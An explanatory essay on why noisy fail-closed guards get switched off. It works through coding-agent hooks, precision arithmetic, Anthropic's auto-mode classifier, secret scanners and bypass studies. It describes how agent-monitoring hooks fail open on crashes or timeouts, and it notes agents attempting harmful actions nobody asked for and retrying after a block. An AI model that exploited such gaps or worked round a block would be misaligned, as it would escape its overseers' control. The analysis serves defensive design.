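# Why false positives get fail-closed security controls switched off

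## What a fail-closed guard does, and the claim to be tested

A guard is an automatic check that can block an action before it happens. Developers use guards to catch passwords left in files before code is committed, and to stop AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on a developer's machine, from running commands that would destroy work. Many guards are hooks, which are programs that a tool runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before each commit or agent command. A fail-closed guard blocks the action if the guard malfunctions or cannot determine whether the action is safe, while a fail-open guard allows it. A common objection to fail-closed guards is that if they keep blocking legitimate work, people get irritated and switch them off, which leaves no protection at all.

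### A guard that its user switches off

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a hook against forced pushes, which can erase other people's commits from a shared repository. The hook reads every command before the agent runs it and blocks any that contains the words "git push --force". On the first day, it blocks the agent from adding a line to the project log reminding the team not to use that command, and then from writing a test file that has the phrase in its sample data. The next day it blocks a command that only prints a line from the project's rules for contributors. None of these would have pushed anything, but the hook searches the whole text of a command, so it also matches quotations of the phrase. The developer has a release to get out, so they comment out the check in the hook's script, meaning to repair it next week. After that, the hook still runs before every command but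 doesn't block any of them.

The example combines two things reported by different people: hooks that match text do block harmless commands in this way, and developers do disable hooks that annoy them. Rentier Digital's *I Built 11 Claude Code Hooks. 6 Died in 3 Days* describes how one developer installed eleven hooks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and disabled six within three days. The developer disabled three of the six because of noise: a test runner that added four to eight seconds to every file save, a style checker that repeated another hook's errors, and a warning that appeared every twenty minutes. None of those three had wrongly stopped a command, and the developer kept the hook against forced pushes, which had caught a real one on its first day. The account therefore shows irritation leading to removal, which is close to the objection but not the same. A Proxify playbook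 for teams is closer to the objection. It advises people who find a shared hook too aggressive to override it in their own settings instead of commenting it out, which suggests that some do comment it out.

### Counting right and wrong blocks

Suppose now that the hook checks 1,000 commands and that 20 of them are dangerous. The counts below are invented.

| | Guard blocks | Guard lets through | Total |
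|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The 49 legitimate actions that the guard stopped are false blocks. Four rates follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all checked actions that are dangerous: 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the guard blocks: 18 out of 20, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the guard blocks: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
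- Precision is the share of blocks that were right: 18 out of 67, or about 27%.

The last two are easy to mix up. A vendor could advertise this guard as having a 5% false positive rate while a developer using it complains that 73% of its blocks are wrong, and both would be right. The developer mostly notices the blocks, because the 931 commands that passed without trouble gave no reason to think about the guard.

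There is also a tradeoff between false positives and misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a guard that uses a language model to judge an agent's actions. A fast first filter blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones in a small set of 52 real cases. When a slower second stage reviewed the actions the filter flagged, the false positive rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%.

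The table leaves out coverage, the share of relevant actions that a running guard checks. In the table, we assume the hook checked all of them. But a hook registered only for shell commands does not run when the agent overwrites a file through its editing tool. If the guard checks 600 of 1,000 relevant actions, its coverage is 60%, and its recall on those 600 gives no information about the other 400.

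### Two senses of "fail-closed"

People use "fail-closed" for two behaviours, and a guard can have either without the other. In the first, the guard works properly and blocks an action it classifies as bad or doubtful. In the second, the guard itself fails by crashing, hanging or returning a nonsensical answer, and the system blocks the action because there is no verdict.

Before Claude Code, a coding agent, runs a command, it sends the command's details to any matching hook, waits for the hook to finish, and reads its output and exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, exit code 0 with no output lets the command proceed to the ordinary permission check. Exit code 2 blocks the command. Any other code counts as an error in the hook, and by default the command goes ahead. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, documents the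 same rules for exit codes. GitHub documented different rules for its Copilot agent in May 2026. Exit code 2 was only a warning, and a hook had to print an explicit "deny" to block a command.

| Hook's result before a command | Claude Code | Cursor | GitHub Copilot (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit "deny" in its output | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Exit code 2 | Blocks | Blocks | Warns, command runs |
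| Any other error code, no valid output | Command runs by default | Command runs by default | Command runs |

Claude Code and Copilot both handle timeouts as in the bottom row, so a hook that hangs does not block the command by default. All three products therefore fail closed in the first sense but, by default, fail open in the second.

Two details in these documents could mislead someone writing a guard. Unix programs conventionally report failure with exit code 1, but a script that does so blocks nothing in Claude Code unless it also prints something Claude Code can read as a decision. According to GitHub's reference, the command-line version of Copilot also reads the hook settings that a repository keeps for Claude Code, so a hook that relies on exit code 2 would block a command in Claude Code but only warn about it in Copilot.

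Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has let authors set individual hooks to block when they fail. The setting applies when a hook cannot start, exits with an unexpected code, times out or prints invalid output. *Your Claude Code hooks probably fail open*, by the developer redpa, describes the kind of failure this setting addresses. A typo caused redpa's hook against destructive commands to crash on startup. Claude Code ran the next command anyway, and redpa found out only while reading the logs for another reason. (Anthropic's current reference describes an error notice in the session transcript for such crashes, but redpa recalls no warning.) According to redpa, many published hooks also catch their own errors and then exit normally. The new setting would not help with those, because Claude Code cannot distinguish a hook that catches an error and exits with code 0 from one that found nothing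 to block.

Some developers prefer a guard that lets commands through when it crashes. In *The Claude Code hook that ended --no-verify commits forever*, Spasov presents a hook that stops the agent from skipping a project's pre-commit checks. It blocks on a match but lets the command through on malformed input. Spasov reasons that a hook that blocks when it crashes could leave a developer unable to run any command, which he considers worse than a rare miss for a tool in use all day. He grants that a high-stakes control might need to block when it crashes.

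Cursor users have complained both about hooks that fail open and about hooks that fail closed. In the forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user describes a hook meant to stop pushes. Special characters in one command garbled the hook's answer, so Cursor could not read it and let the push through. The user argued that Cursor should block the action when it cannot read the answer. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, from around May 2026, a newer version of the editor had begun to treat an empty answer as invalid and block the action. That user said the editor was unusable, and the reply confirmed a bug.

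The choice affects the number of false blocks. A broken guard that blocks everything has a false positive rate of 100%, however good its rules are. If the hook in the table crashed and blocked the next 100 commands, about 98 of them would be legitimate at the same base rate. That is twice as many false blocks as its crude text matching produced over all 1,000 commands.

### Where the idea comes from

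Failing closed follows the principle of "fail-safe defaults", one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It says that a system should refuse access unless some rule grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot come in through and insiders may use only in an emergency.

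Saltzer and Schroeder justified fail-safe defaults by comparing the effects of design mistakes. A mistake in a system that grants permission explicitly tends to refuse someone who should have access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a system that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which ordinary use may never reveal. The hook in the opening example did not use fail-safe defaults. It blocked one phrase and allowed everything else, so a destructive command its author had not thought of would have passed. The present-day use of "fail-closed" for crashes and timeouts extends the principle beyond the original rule about granting access.

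The same list of eight includes "psychological acceptability". Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the human interface of a protection mechanism to be easy enough that people would routinely apply it correctly. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* takes this to mean chiefly that the controls should match the user's mental picture of the protection. That is a different requirement from having few false positives, and a guard that rarely errs could still fail it if nobody can understand its refusals. The forced-push hook both produces false positives and fails to match its user's mental picture, since the user thinks of a push as something the agent does and the hook treats it as a string of characters.

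The two principles can support each other, but they conflict when a guard cannot judge its cases well. A guard that refuses by default will refuse every case its designer forgot, and each refusal of legitimate work makes it harder to live with. The argument for fail-safe defaults depends on someone noticing a wrongful refusal and correcting the rule. That may well happen in a workplace where a separate team runs the guard. But the developer with the forced-push hook is both the person refused and the person who controls the guard, and disabling a check takes less time than repairing it. To avoid this outcome, Spasov's hook examines each part of a chained command separately, which he says makes "the difference between a hook people trust and one they rip out" after it stops something innocent.

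### The claim

The objection to noisy fail-closed guards can now be stated as an argument with four premises:

1. Most of the guard's blocks are mistaken.
2. Mistaken blocks lead people to remove the guard, that is, to disable or uninstall it.
3. A removed guard has no coverage, so it protects no better than one that nobody installed.
4. Nobody notices that the guard is gone, so nobody restores it.

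It concludes from these that a guard with low precision, meaning that most of its blocks are wrong, will end up stopping nothing, however high its recall.

The first premise is that precision is below one half, which the guard in the table would easily satisfy. The second is about behaviour, and removing the guard is the most drastic thing an annoyed person can do. They may instead bypass it, which lets a single action past, or create a standing override, which is a setting or rule that lets a whole class of actions past until someone revokes it. Both leave the guard running for everything else. Removal is common enough that product documentation provides for it. GitHub's reference lists silencing slow or noisy hooks as one reason to use the switch that turns hooks off.

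The third premise is close to true by definition, but it omits that removing one guard can mean switching off others too. According to Anthropic's reference, a Claude Code user cannot disable a single hook and keep it in the configuration. The user must either delete that hook's entry or switch off every hook they control, including those that caused no trouble. Rentier Digital goes further than the fourth premise, arguing that a disabled hook is worse than none because its owner still feels protected and may take risks as a result.

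A small formula shows what the conclusion amounts to. If dangerous actions are spread evenly over the times when the guard is on and the times when it is off, then

share of dangerous actions stopped = coverage × recall.

A guard with 90% recall that runs for one week in ten stops 9% of the dangerous actions, while a guard with 60% recall that nobody turns off stops 60%. Precision can change this result only by changing coverage, and the claim to be tested is that low precision drives coverage towards zero.

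## Why most blocks are mistaken even when a guard is accurate

Most of a guard's blocks can be mistaken even if the guard rarely errs, because legitimate actions usually far outnumber dangerous ones. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* illustrates this with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. In a population of a million, the test finds 99 of the 100 sick people but also flags about 10,000 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting a positive result.

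### The precision formula

Bayes' theorem expresses precision, the probability that a blocked action is dangerous, through quantities that are easier to measure:

P(dangerous | blocked) = P(dangerous) × P(blocked | dangerous) / P(blocked)

The vertical bar means "given". P(dangerous) is the base rate and P(blocked | dangerous) is recall. P(blocked) is the share of all actions that the guard blocks, and it has two parts: the dangerous actions it rightly blocks (base rate × recall) and the legitimate actions it wrongly blocks ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate). Putting these in gives:

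precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

With the forced-push hook's rates, this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), the same 27% as in the earlier count.

It is often more convenient to compare right and wrong blocks directly:

right blocks / wrong blocks = base rate / (1 − base rate) × recall / false positive rate

Doubling recall improves the ratio of correct to mistaken blocks exactly as much as halving the false positive rate. But recall cannot go above 100%, so if a guard already catches 83% of dangerous actions, raising its recall can improve the ratio by a fifth at most. Its false positive rate could change much further, falling by a factor of ten or a thousand. When threats are rare, the ratio starts so low that raising it by a fifth adds only a few percentage points or less to precision.

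### Axelsson's intrusion detector

Axelsson published his calculation for intrusion detection systems, which search activity logs and raise an alarm at signs of a break-in, in 2000. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who also has other duties. Such a site could log about 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate of intrusion records is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

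If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 legitimate event in 100,000, its precision is about 66%. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% reduces precision only to about 58%. If recall stays perfect but the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a detector with perfect recall raises two real alarms a day, along with one false alarm at the lower false positive rate or about 100 at the higher rate.

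He then compared this standard with published tests of real detectors. A few came close, but several others had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. He estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be correct.

Axelsson took 50% as the highest share of false alarms that a security officer could work with, and he thought even that was generous. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most people would have completely lost faith in a device by that point. He acknowledged that nobody had run such an experiment in intrusion detection, and that his intrusion rate was an assumption. The arithmetic holds whatever the figures, but the claim about operators needs separate evidence. His systems only raised alarms, whereas with a fail-closed guard, each of those 100 daily false alarms would have stopped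 somebody's work.

By Axelsson's own formula, a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is right in half of its alarms once attacks make up about 1 in 1,000 events. Yet Axelsson doubted that a rise in attacks would ever solve the problem of false alarms, and suggested that they would have to reach "30% or more" of activity. A detector with perfect recall would need a base rate of 30% to be right half the time only if it wrongly flagged about 43% of legitimate events.

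### A coding agent's commands

The same calculation works for a coding agent. Anthropic reported that the fast filter in Claude Code's auto mode classifier has a false positive rate of 8.5% and recall of 93.4% on its own, and that adding the second stage lowers these to 0.4% and 83%. Anthropic's article does not give the base rate that the calculation also needs, so this example assumes that 1 checked action in 1,000 is dangerous.

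If 100 out of 100,000 checked actions were dangerous, the filter alone would block 93 of them, along with about 8,490 legitimate actions, so its precision would be about 1%. The two stages together would block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 legitimate ones, for a precision of about 17%, which means about five out of six blocks would still be mistaken. In a session with 200 checked actions, a developer could expect 17 false blocks from the filter alone and 0.8 from the two stages together.

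These precision figures depend heavily on the assumed base rate:

| Assumed base rate | Precision, filter alone | Precision, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 10 | 55% | 96% |

The two-stage guard passes 50% precision at a base rate of about 1 in 200, while the filter alone does so at about 1 in 12. The number of false blocks hardly changes across the first three rows because nearly all the actions in each row are legitimate. A developer whose agent often attempts dangerous actions would see about as many false blocks as one whose agent seldom does, but many more justified blocks.

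It is hard to say which row is realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 6.3% of sessions in which people approved actions by hand contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This figure can't serve as a base rate because Anthropic included only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and it counted sessions rather than actions.

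Uncertainty about recall matters much less. Anthropic estimated the 83% from just 52 dangerous actions, so the true figure could be quite different. But at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, any recall between 70% and 95% would put precision between 15% and 19%. In the later article, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands prepared for a study, which would give a precision of 18%.

Precision is so sensitive to the false positive rate that the rate needs a closer look. Anthropic measured it on 10,000 tool calls (individual uses of a tool, such as running a command) by its own employees. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the developer is working in, so someone whose work involves many other servers may well get more false blocks until they add those servers to its settings. False positive results from one set of data also may not hold on another. *Boundary-Mutation Testing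 for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) compared three secret scanners, which search code for passwords and access keys, and found that their ranking by false positives reversed between artificial test files and real code.

### Records, actions and sessions

These rates also depend on what counts as a single case. Suppose Axelsson's detector judged every record separately, with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Each day it would flag 20 intrusion records and about 10 harmless ones, for a precision of 67%. But the security officer investigates incidents, and the 20 correct flags come from only two intrusions. If the 10 mistakes are scattered through the log, the officer has 12 incidents to investigate, and only two are real, so precision by incident is 17%. Axelsson avoided this problem by treating ten records as one event, and he admitted that he had "somewhat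 skirted the issue".

With a coding agent, precision depends heavily on which actions the classifier checks. Claude Code's rules let the agent read files, search them and edit files inside the project without a classifier check. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them dangerous, and the rules exempt 800 harmless ones. The base rate among the remaining actions is 1 in 200. With the two-stage error rates, precision is about 51%, compared with 17% if the classifier had checked all 1,000 actions at the same rates. The expected number of false blocks also drops from 4 to 0.8. Anthropic does not specify whether its 10,000 tool calls included any that these rules would have exempted. If they did, the false positive rate among the actions the classifier checks in practice is probably higher than 0.4%.

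A developer may think in sessions rather than actions. If each mistake is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false block in a session of n legitimate checked actions is:

1 − (1 − false positive rate)ⁿ

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the chance that a session contains at least one false block is 18% for 50 checked actions, 55% for 200 and 87% for 500. Most sessions with more than about 170 checked actions would contain one. At a rate of 8.5%, a false block is more likely than not after eight actions. These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors probably cluster, since an agent that repeats a similar command may be wrongly blocked each time. Fewer sessions would then have a false block, but those that did would tend to have several.

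*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that one team at the software company Gusto found a block by auto mode in about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, takes this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing people down. The figure isn't enough to show that, because it includes both correct and mistaken blocks. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, mistakes alone would produce a block in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked actions. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the blocks he had seen made sense, which is some evidence against the premise that most blocks are mistaken, though it is one user's impression in a vendor's customer story.

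The same engineer works in sessions of about twenty minutes, while an agent at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ran from ten at night until five in the morning. Even a guard with a low error rate has many chances to block something by mistake during a long unattended run, and nobody is there to correct it.

The trouble a false block causes depends on what happens next. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue, so a false block often leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. False blocks alone would reach twenty after about 5,000 legitimate checked actions at a false positive rate of 0.4%, or about 235 at 8.5%.

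### Where most blocks are right

The premise is false whenever right blocks outnumber wrong ones. By the ratio given earlier, this happens when:

base rate / (1 − base rate) > false positive rate / recall

Most blocks can be correct even when dangerous actions are rare, as long as those actions are common compared with the guard's mistakes. A guard against leaked secrets can meet this condition, because developers leak secrets fairly often and some secrets are easy to recognise.

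GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, counted 28.65 million new secrets in about 1.94 billion public GitHub commits in 2025. It gives the leak rate as 1.5%, and as 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code's help. The 1.5% appears to be secrets divided by commits, so the share of commits with at least one secret is lower if some contain several. The count also depends on the accuracy of GitGuardian's own detectors. But even a third of the 1.5% rate would be five times the 1 in 1,000 assumed for the coding agent. At a base rate of 1.5%, most blocks by a scanner with 90% recall would be correct if it blocked fewer than about 1.4% of clean commits.

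How hard that is depends on what the secret looks like. Many of GitHub's older access tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, the same format as Git's commit identifiers, so a scanner could not tell them apart by form. In 2021 GitHub introduced tokens that begin with a recognisable prefix, such as "ghp_", and end with a six-character checksum. The checksum is computed from the rest of the token, so a scanner can test whether a string is a properly formed token without consulting GitHub's database. A random string with the right prefix would pass a 32-bit checksum about once in four billion tries. GitHub expected the prefix alone to bring the false positive rate down to 0.5% and the checksum to "virtually" eliminate false positives, but it did not explain whether the 0.5% was a share of alerts or of harmless strings.

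GitHub uses this difference in push protection, which blocks a push when it finds a secret in the code. GitHub (2022) launched it with 69 patterns, all for token types it could detect accurately. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* now lists 532 patterns for particular service providers, but push protection covers only recent token versions that the scanner can identify with confidence. GitHub leaves out older versions because they are more likely to cause needless blocks. Organisations can also change which patterns block a push, and GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern configuration data* describes the figures they can consult for each pattern, including its percentage of false positives.

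Independent evidence suggests that this approach can keep precision above one half. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared nine scanners on 818 public repositories in which researchers had labelled the secrets by hand. GitHub's scanner had a precision of 75% across all its alerts, not just those for the patterns that can block a push. The open-source scanner Gitleaks came second with 46%, and five of the nine tools were below 7%. The comparison counted any alert that did not match a labelled secret as false, so secrets missing from the labels would make a tool's precision look lower than it was. GitHub's scanner found only 36% of the distinct secrets, while Gitleaks found 88%.

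In the labelled data, the base rate also varies widely with the kind of string. Among strings that looked like API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service, 4,529 of 5,162 were real secrets, so a guard that blocked them all would have a precision of 88%. In the category "Other", which consists mostly of random strings and harmless identifiers, only 524 of 66,690 were real, and blocking them all would have a precision below 1%. The researchers who labelled the strings also assigned these categories, so a scanner might not separate them as neatly.

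A rule named after a provider can also have low precision. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, ran the open-source scanner TruffleHog on repositories from GitHub, GitLab and Gitee, and had security specialists review 2,000 of its findings. Fewer than 3.4% were genuine leaks. The rules for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72.4% of the findings, many of which were commit identifiers or default configuration files. GitHub's newer token format was meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

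Passwords are even harder to detect because people can choose almost any string. GitHub uses a language model to find them, and *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports that the results have been less precise than those for provider patterns. GitHub added a step that examines how the code uses each suspected secret. In a test on alerts that customers had confirmed as false, the step removed about 76% of them. If it discarded no real secrets, it would improve the ratio of right to wrong alerts about fourfold. A detector with 10% precision would then reach about 31%, which is still too low for blocking if most blocks have to be right.

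## What the blocked person counts as a false positive

To measure precision, someone has to decide whether each blocked action was dangerous. Researchers who compare secret scanners do this by labelling strings by hand. A developer whose push has just failed judges more quickly, mostly on whether the interruption was worth it, and may dismiss a correct block or accept a mistaken one. Whether the guard stays on depends on these quick judgements, which can suggest an error rate far from the real one.

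### Google's "effective false positive"

Google's engineers ran into this difference while building tools for static analysis, which searches a program's code for faults without running it. In *Tricorder*, a paper on the platform that runs many of these analyses, Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015) explain that the term "false positive" caused confusion because it meant an incorrect report to people who write analysers, but any unwanted report to developers. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* defines an "effective false positive" as an issue on which developers took no positive action after seeing it. Google allows up to 10% effective false positives for checks in code review and none for checks that stop a build.

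The two counts can differ in either direction. One Java check at Google warns about calls to the "contains" method on a hash table, which stores values under keys, because the method looks for a value and the programmer may have meant to look for a key. The warning is wrong if the programmer did mean to look for a value. But Google's chapter on static analysis notes that another method, "containsValue", does the same thing and has a clearer name. If the programmer switches to it, the incorrect warning is not an effective false positive.

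Some checkers rely on annotations, which are notes in the code about, for example, which lock protects which variable. Such a checker may flag a safe variable only because the developer left out an annotation. Researchers normally count that report as correct, since the tool needs the missing information, but some developers at Google called it a false positive because the code had no bug.

The definition needs some adjustment for a guard that blocks. A developer can ignore a code review comment, but after a block they must change the action, give it up or bypass the guard. Bypassing the guard is the closest equivalent to taking no positive action. Counting bypasses misses some wasted effort, though, because a developer who rewrites a harmless line so that a scanner will accept it has taken positive action, even though the block was a mistake.

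The definition could also make part of the objection to noisy guards circular. If a false positive is whatever people fail to act on, then people fail to act on false positives by definition. The premise that mistaken blocks lead people to remove a guard can be tested only if "mistaken" means that the blocked action was legitimate, regardless of what the person did next.

### FindBugs at Google

The program FindBugs searches Java code for patterns that tend to cause bugs. A small team at Google tried three times to make it part of developers' routine. In 2006 the team began running it every night over the whole codebase and listing the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. The team then sorted new findings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed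 640, or 16% of those reviewed.

The low number of fixes does not mean that FindBugs was usually wrong. Pugh (2012), who led the FindBugs project, reported that in more than 81% of about 8,000 reviews that week, the engineer judged that Google must or should fix the issue. Pugh also noted that the mistakes FindBugs found at Google were not causing problems in production. If only those 640 fixes count as positive action, 84% of the reviewed warnings were effective false positives. If filing a bug report counts too, the share was around half. (Pugh also mentions more than 1,500 issues removed in several days, which would lower the 84% to about 62%.)

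In the third attempt, FindBugs ran whenever a developer sent a change for review and posted its findings as comments in the review thread. Developers could suppress false positives and filter the comments by confidence level. Google ended this when it replaced its code-review tool in 2011. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* attributes the decision to effective false positives, which had made developers lose confidence in FindBugs, and to individual settings, which meant that people working on the same code saw different results. Sadowski and colleagues add that results often arrived late or out of date. In 2014 only 35 developers used the command-line version of FindBugs, and 20 of them used it just once.

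This only partly supports the claim that false positives get checks removed. FindBugs never blocked anything in code review, so its false positives were less disruptive than false blocks would have been. Google also dropped it centrally while replacing another tool, which is different from developers switching it off one by one.

Individual settings caused trouble again in an early version of the later platform. Its C++ style checker also ran on Objective-C files, where its results were useless, and Objective-C developers used their settings to hide them. When Google removed the settings, developers started to complain, and the platform team found and fixed the fault.

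### A correct check that people reported as wrong

In 2014 Google's Error Prone team, which adds checks to the Java compiler, released one for a function that inserts values into text. The function recognises only the placeholder %s, while similar functions accept several kinds. The check warned developers who supplied more values than %s placeholders. About once a week, somebody reported the warning as a mistake because they had counted as many placeholders as values. The check was right every time, because some of those placeholders were of a kind the function did not recognise. The team rewrote the message to state that the function accepts only %s, and the reports stopped.

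The team had only explained the refusal better, without making the check more accurate. For another analyser, which Sadowski and colleagues do not name, 75% of the bug reports that developers filed through the platform came from misreading its messages. Complaints about a guard can therefore far outnumber its errors.

### A year of bypasses at one company

In *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) studied a secret scanner at XTech, their name for a US software company with more than a thousand developers. The scanner checks nearly every push to the company's repositories and blocks any that seems to contain a new secret. The developer can then remove the secret, abandon the change or bypass the scanner. A one-time bypass lets that push through. A permanent bypass is a narrow standing override that makes the scanner ignore that string from then on.

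The logs covered 18 million pushes from June 2019 to May 2020. They contained about 142,000 warnings, or one for every 127 pushes.

| Response to the warning | Warnings | Share | Average attempts to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the secret | 37,000 | 26.2% | 6.6 |
| Abandoned the change | 32,000 | 22.4% | 2.5 |
| One-time bypass | 63,000 | 44.2% | 2.6 |
| Permanent bypass | 10,000 | 7.2% | 0.6 |

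Developers bypassed 51.4% of the warnings. Removing a secret took, on average, about two and a half times as many attempts as a one-time bypass, although a few extreme cases, some with around 400 attempts, raise that average. Rahman and colleagues suspect that developers find secrets hard to remove, but they did not test this. Of the developers who had received at least one warning, 20% let through 85% of the potential secrets that reached the repositories.

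The logs don't show which warnings were correct, so the researchers also sent a survey to 451 full-time employees who had bypassed a warning in the previous seven days. They kept the period short so people would remember their reasons, and they included a link to the code that had been flagged. The survey was anonymous because some people in the pilot had worried about being blamed for security holes. The researchers received 113 replies.

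| What the respondent said about the warning | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It was not a real credential | 50 | 44% |
| It was already in the code | 7 | 6% |
| It was real, and we have removed it | 16 | 14% |
| It was real, and we intend to remove it | 9 | 8% |
| It was real, and we will leave it | 16 | 14% |
| Answered in their own words | 15 | 13% |

Rahman and colleagues add the first two rows to get their main result, that developers considered 50% of these warnings false. But the two rows describe different errors. A string that was already in the code may well be a real secret, and one respondent who gave this reason had only sorted existing settings alphabetically. The researchers also attributed 11 of the 15 free-text answers to faults in the tool, and including those would raise the share to 60%.

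Three of the 50 respondents who denied that the scanner had found a real credential were also mistaken, because they went on to describe one. Two of these credentials protected test systems, and the third was still in the repository's history after the developer deleted it from the current code. By Google's definition, as many as 86% of the warnings were effective false positives, because only 16 respondents had clearly acted on theirs by the time of the survey.

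Respondents who left a real credential in place mostly thought the risk was low. Eight said the credential was not for a production system, and six said it protected nothing of much value. Rahman and colleagues disagree with this reasoning because an attacker can use a minor secret to reach more valuable systems. The developers had information about a secret's value that the scanner lacked, but they may have misjudged the risk.

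The evidence for time pressure is weaker. Only the nine people who still intended to remove a secret were counted in the question about what had stopped them, and they could choose several reasons. Three said that removing it would endanger a deadline, and three said it was too difficult in the time they had. The most common answer, chosen by four people, was that they did not know what to use instead.

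These numbers weaken the idea that false positives are the main reason people bypass a guard. If the 50% figure holds for all bypasses, bypassed false positives made up about 26% of all warnings. The scanner's precision would have been 74% if every other warning was correct. Even if every abandoned change was also a false positive, precision would have been about 52%. Developers may therefore have bypassed half of the scanner's warnings even though most of its warnings were correct.

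The same figures suggest that if all the false warnings had been removed and developers had otherwise behaved as before, they would still have bypassed roughly 35% to 50% of the remaining warnings.

Both estimates extrapolate heavily from a small survey. Three quarters of the people contacted did not reply, and the survey excluded those who had used only the permanent bypass. Some developers may have removed harmless strings to get their push through, which would make the scanner's precision lower than these estimates. Developers who have seen many false warnings may also start bypassing correct ones without reading them, which a survey about a single recent warning would not reveal.

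The study also measured how developers bypassed the scanner, not whether they removed it, because XTech had built it into its code-hosting services. Later scans picked up the secrets that developers let through. Bypassing the scanner did not always mean disliking it, since nine respondents said without being asked that they found it useful.

### When the guard cannot finish its check

A fail-closed guard has another source of false blocks, which tests of its rules would not detect. Let f be its false positive rate when it works properly, and let d be the share of checks that it cannot complete because it has crashed, timed out or lost a service it needs. A legitimate action gets through only if the guard completes the check and judges it correctly, which has probability (1 − d)(1 − f). Subtracting this from 1 gives the total:

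total false-block rate = f + (1 − f)d

This assumes that the guard is as likely to fail on a legitimate action as on a dangerous one.

The second term can easily be larger than the first. The two-stage classifier in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in Anthropic's tests. If a guard with that error rate failed to complete 1% of its checks and blocked those actions too, its total false-block rate would be 1.4%. At the earlier assumed base rate of 1 dangerous action in 1,000, its precision would drop from 17% to about 6%. Improving the rules enough to cut f from 0.4% to 0.1% would only reduce the total to 1.1%. With f at 0.4% and steady use, about three hours of downtime a month would be enough for failures to cause as many false blocks as the rules do.

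If the guard failed open, the same faults would add no false blocks, but they would reduce recall from 83% to about 82% if dangerous actions were spread evenly over time. Recall could fall much further if an attacker could make the guard fail when they wanted.

A fault in one part of a security control can make the whole control a nuisance. Unratified, a personal blog, describes Parry, a scanner that looks for malicious instructions hidden in files that Claude Code reads. One of Parry's six layers of checks uses a machine-learning model that runs as a separate program. When that program is down, Parry asks the developer to confirm every tool use, even though the other five layers still work. This can mean dozens of prompts in a session. According to the blog, developers respond by disabling the whole hook, which turns off the five working layers too. The blog doesn't say how many developers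 do this.

### Cloudflare's outages

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters it on the way. Its Bot Management module scores each request to help site owners tell bots from people, and owners can block requests based on the score. A machine-learning model computes the score from about 60 features of the request. Cloudflare lists these features in a file that it updates every few minutes.

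Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions. The change made the query that produced this file return duplicate rows, so the file grew beyond the module's limit of 200 features. Cloudflare's systems then sent it to machines across the whole network.

The effect on a site depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles requests, it was using. The oversized file crashed the newer version, and visitors got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so sites with rules against bots would have turned away many real visitors. Sites on the older version that did not use the scores were unaffected. Core traffic was largely back to normal after about three hours.

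On the newer version, both d and the total false-block rate were close to 100% for the affected requests while the bad file was in use. On the older version, the module still completed its checks but returned useless results, so the fault raised f instead. A setting that controls what a guard does after a crash would not have helped on the older version.

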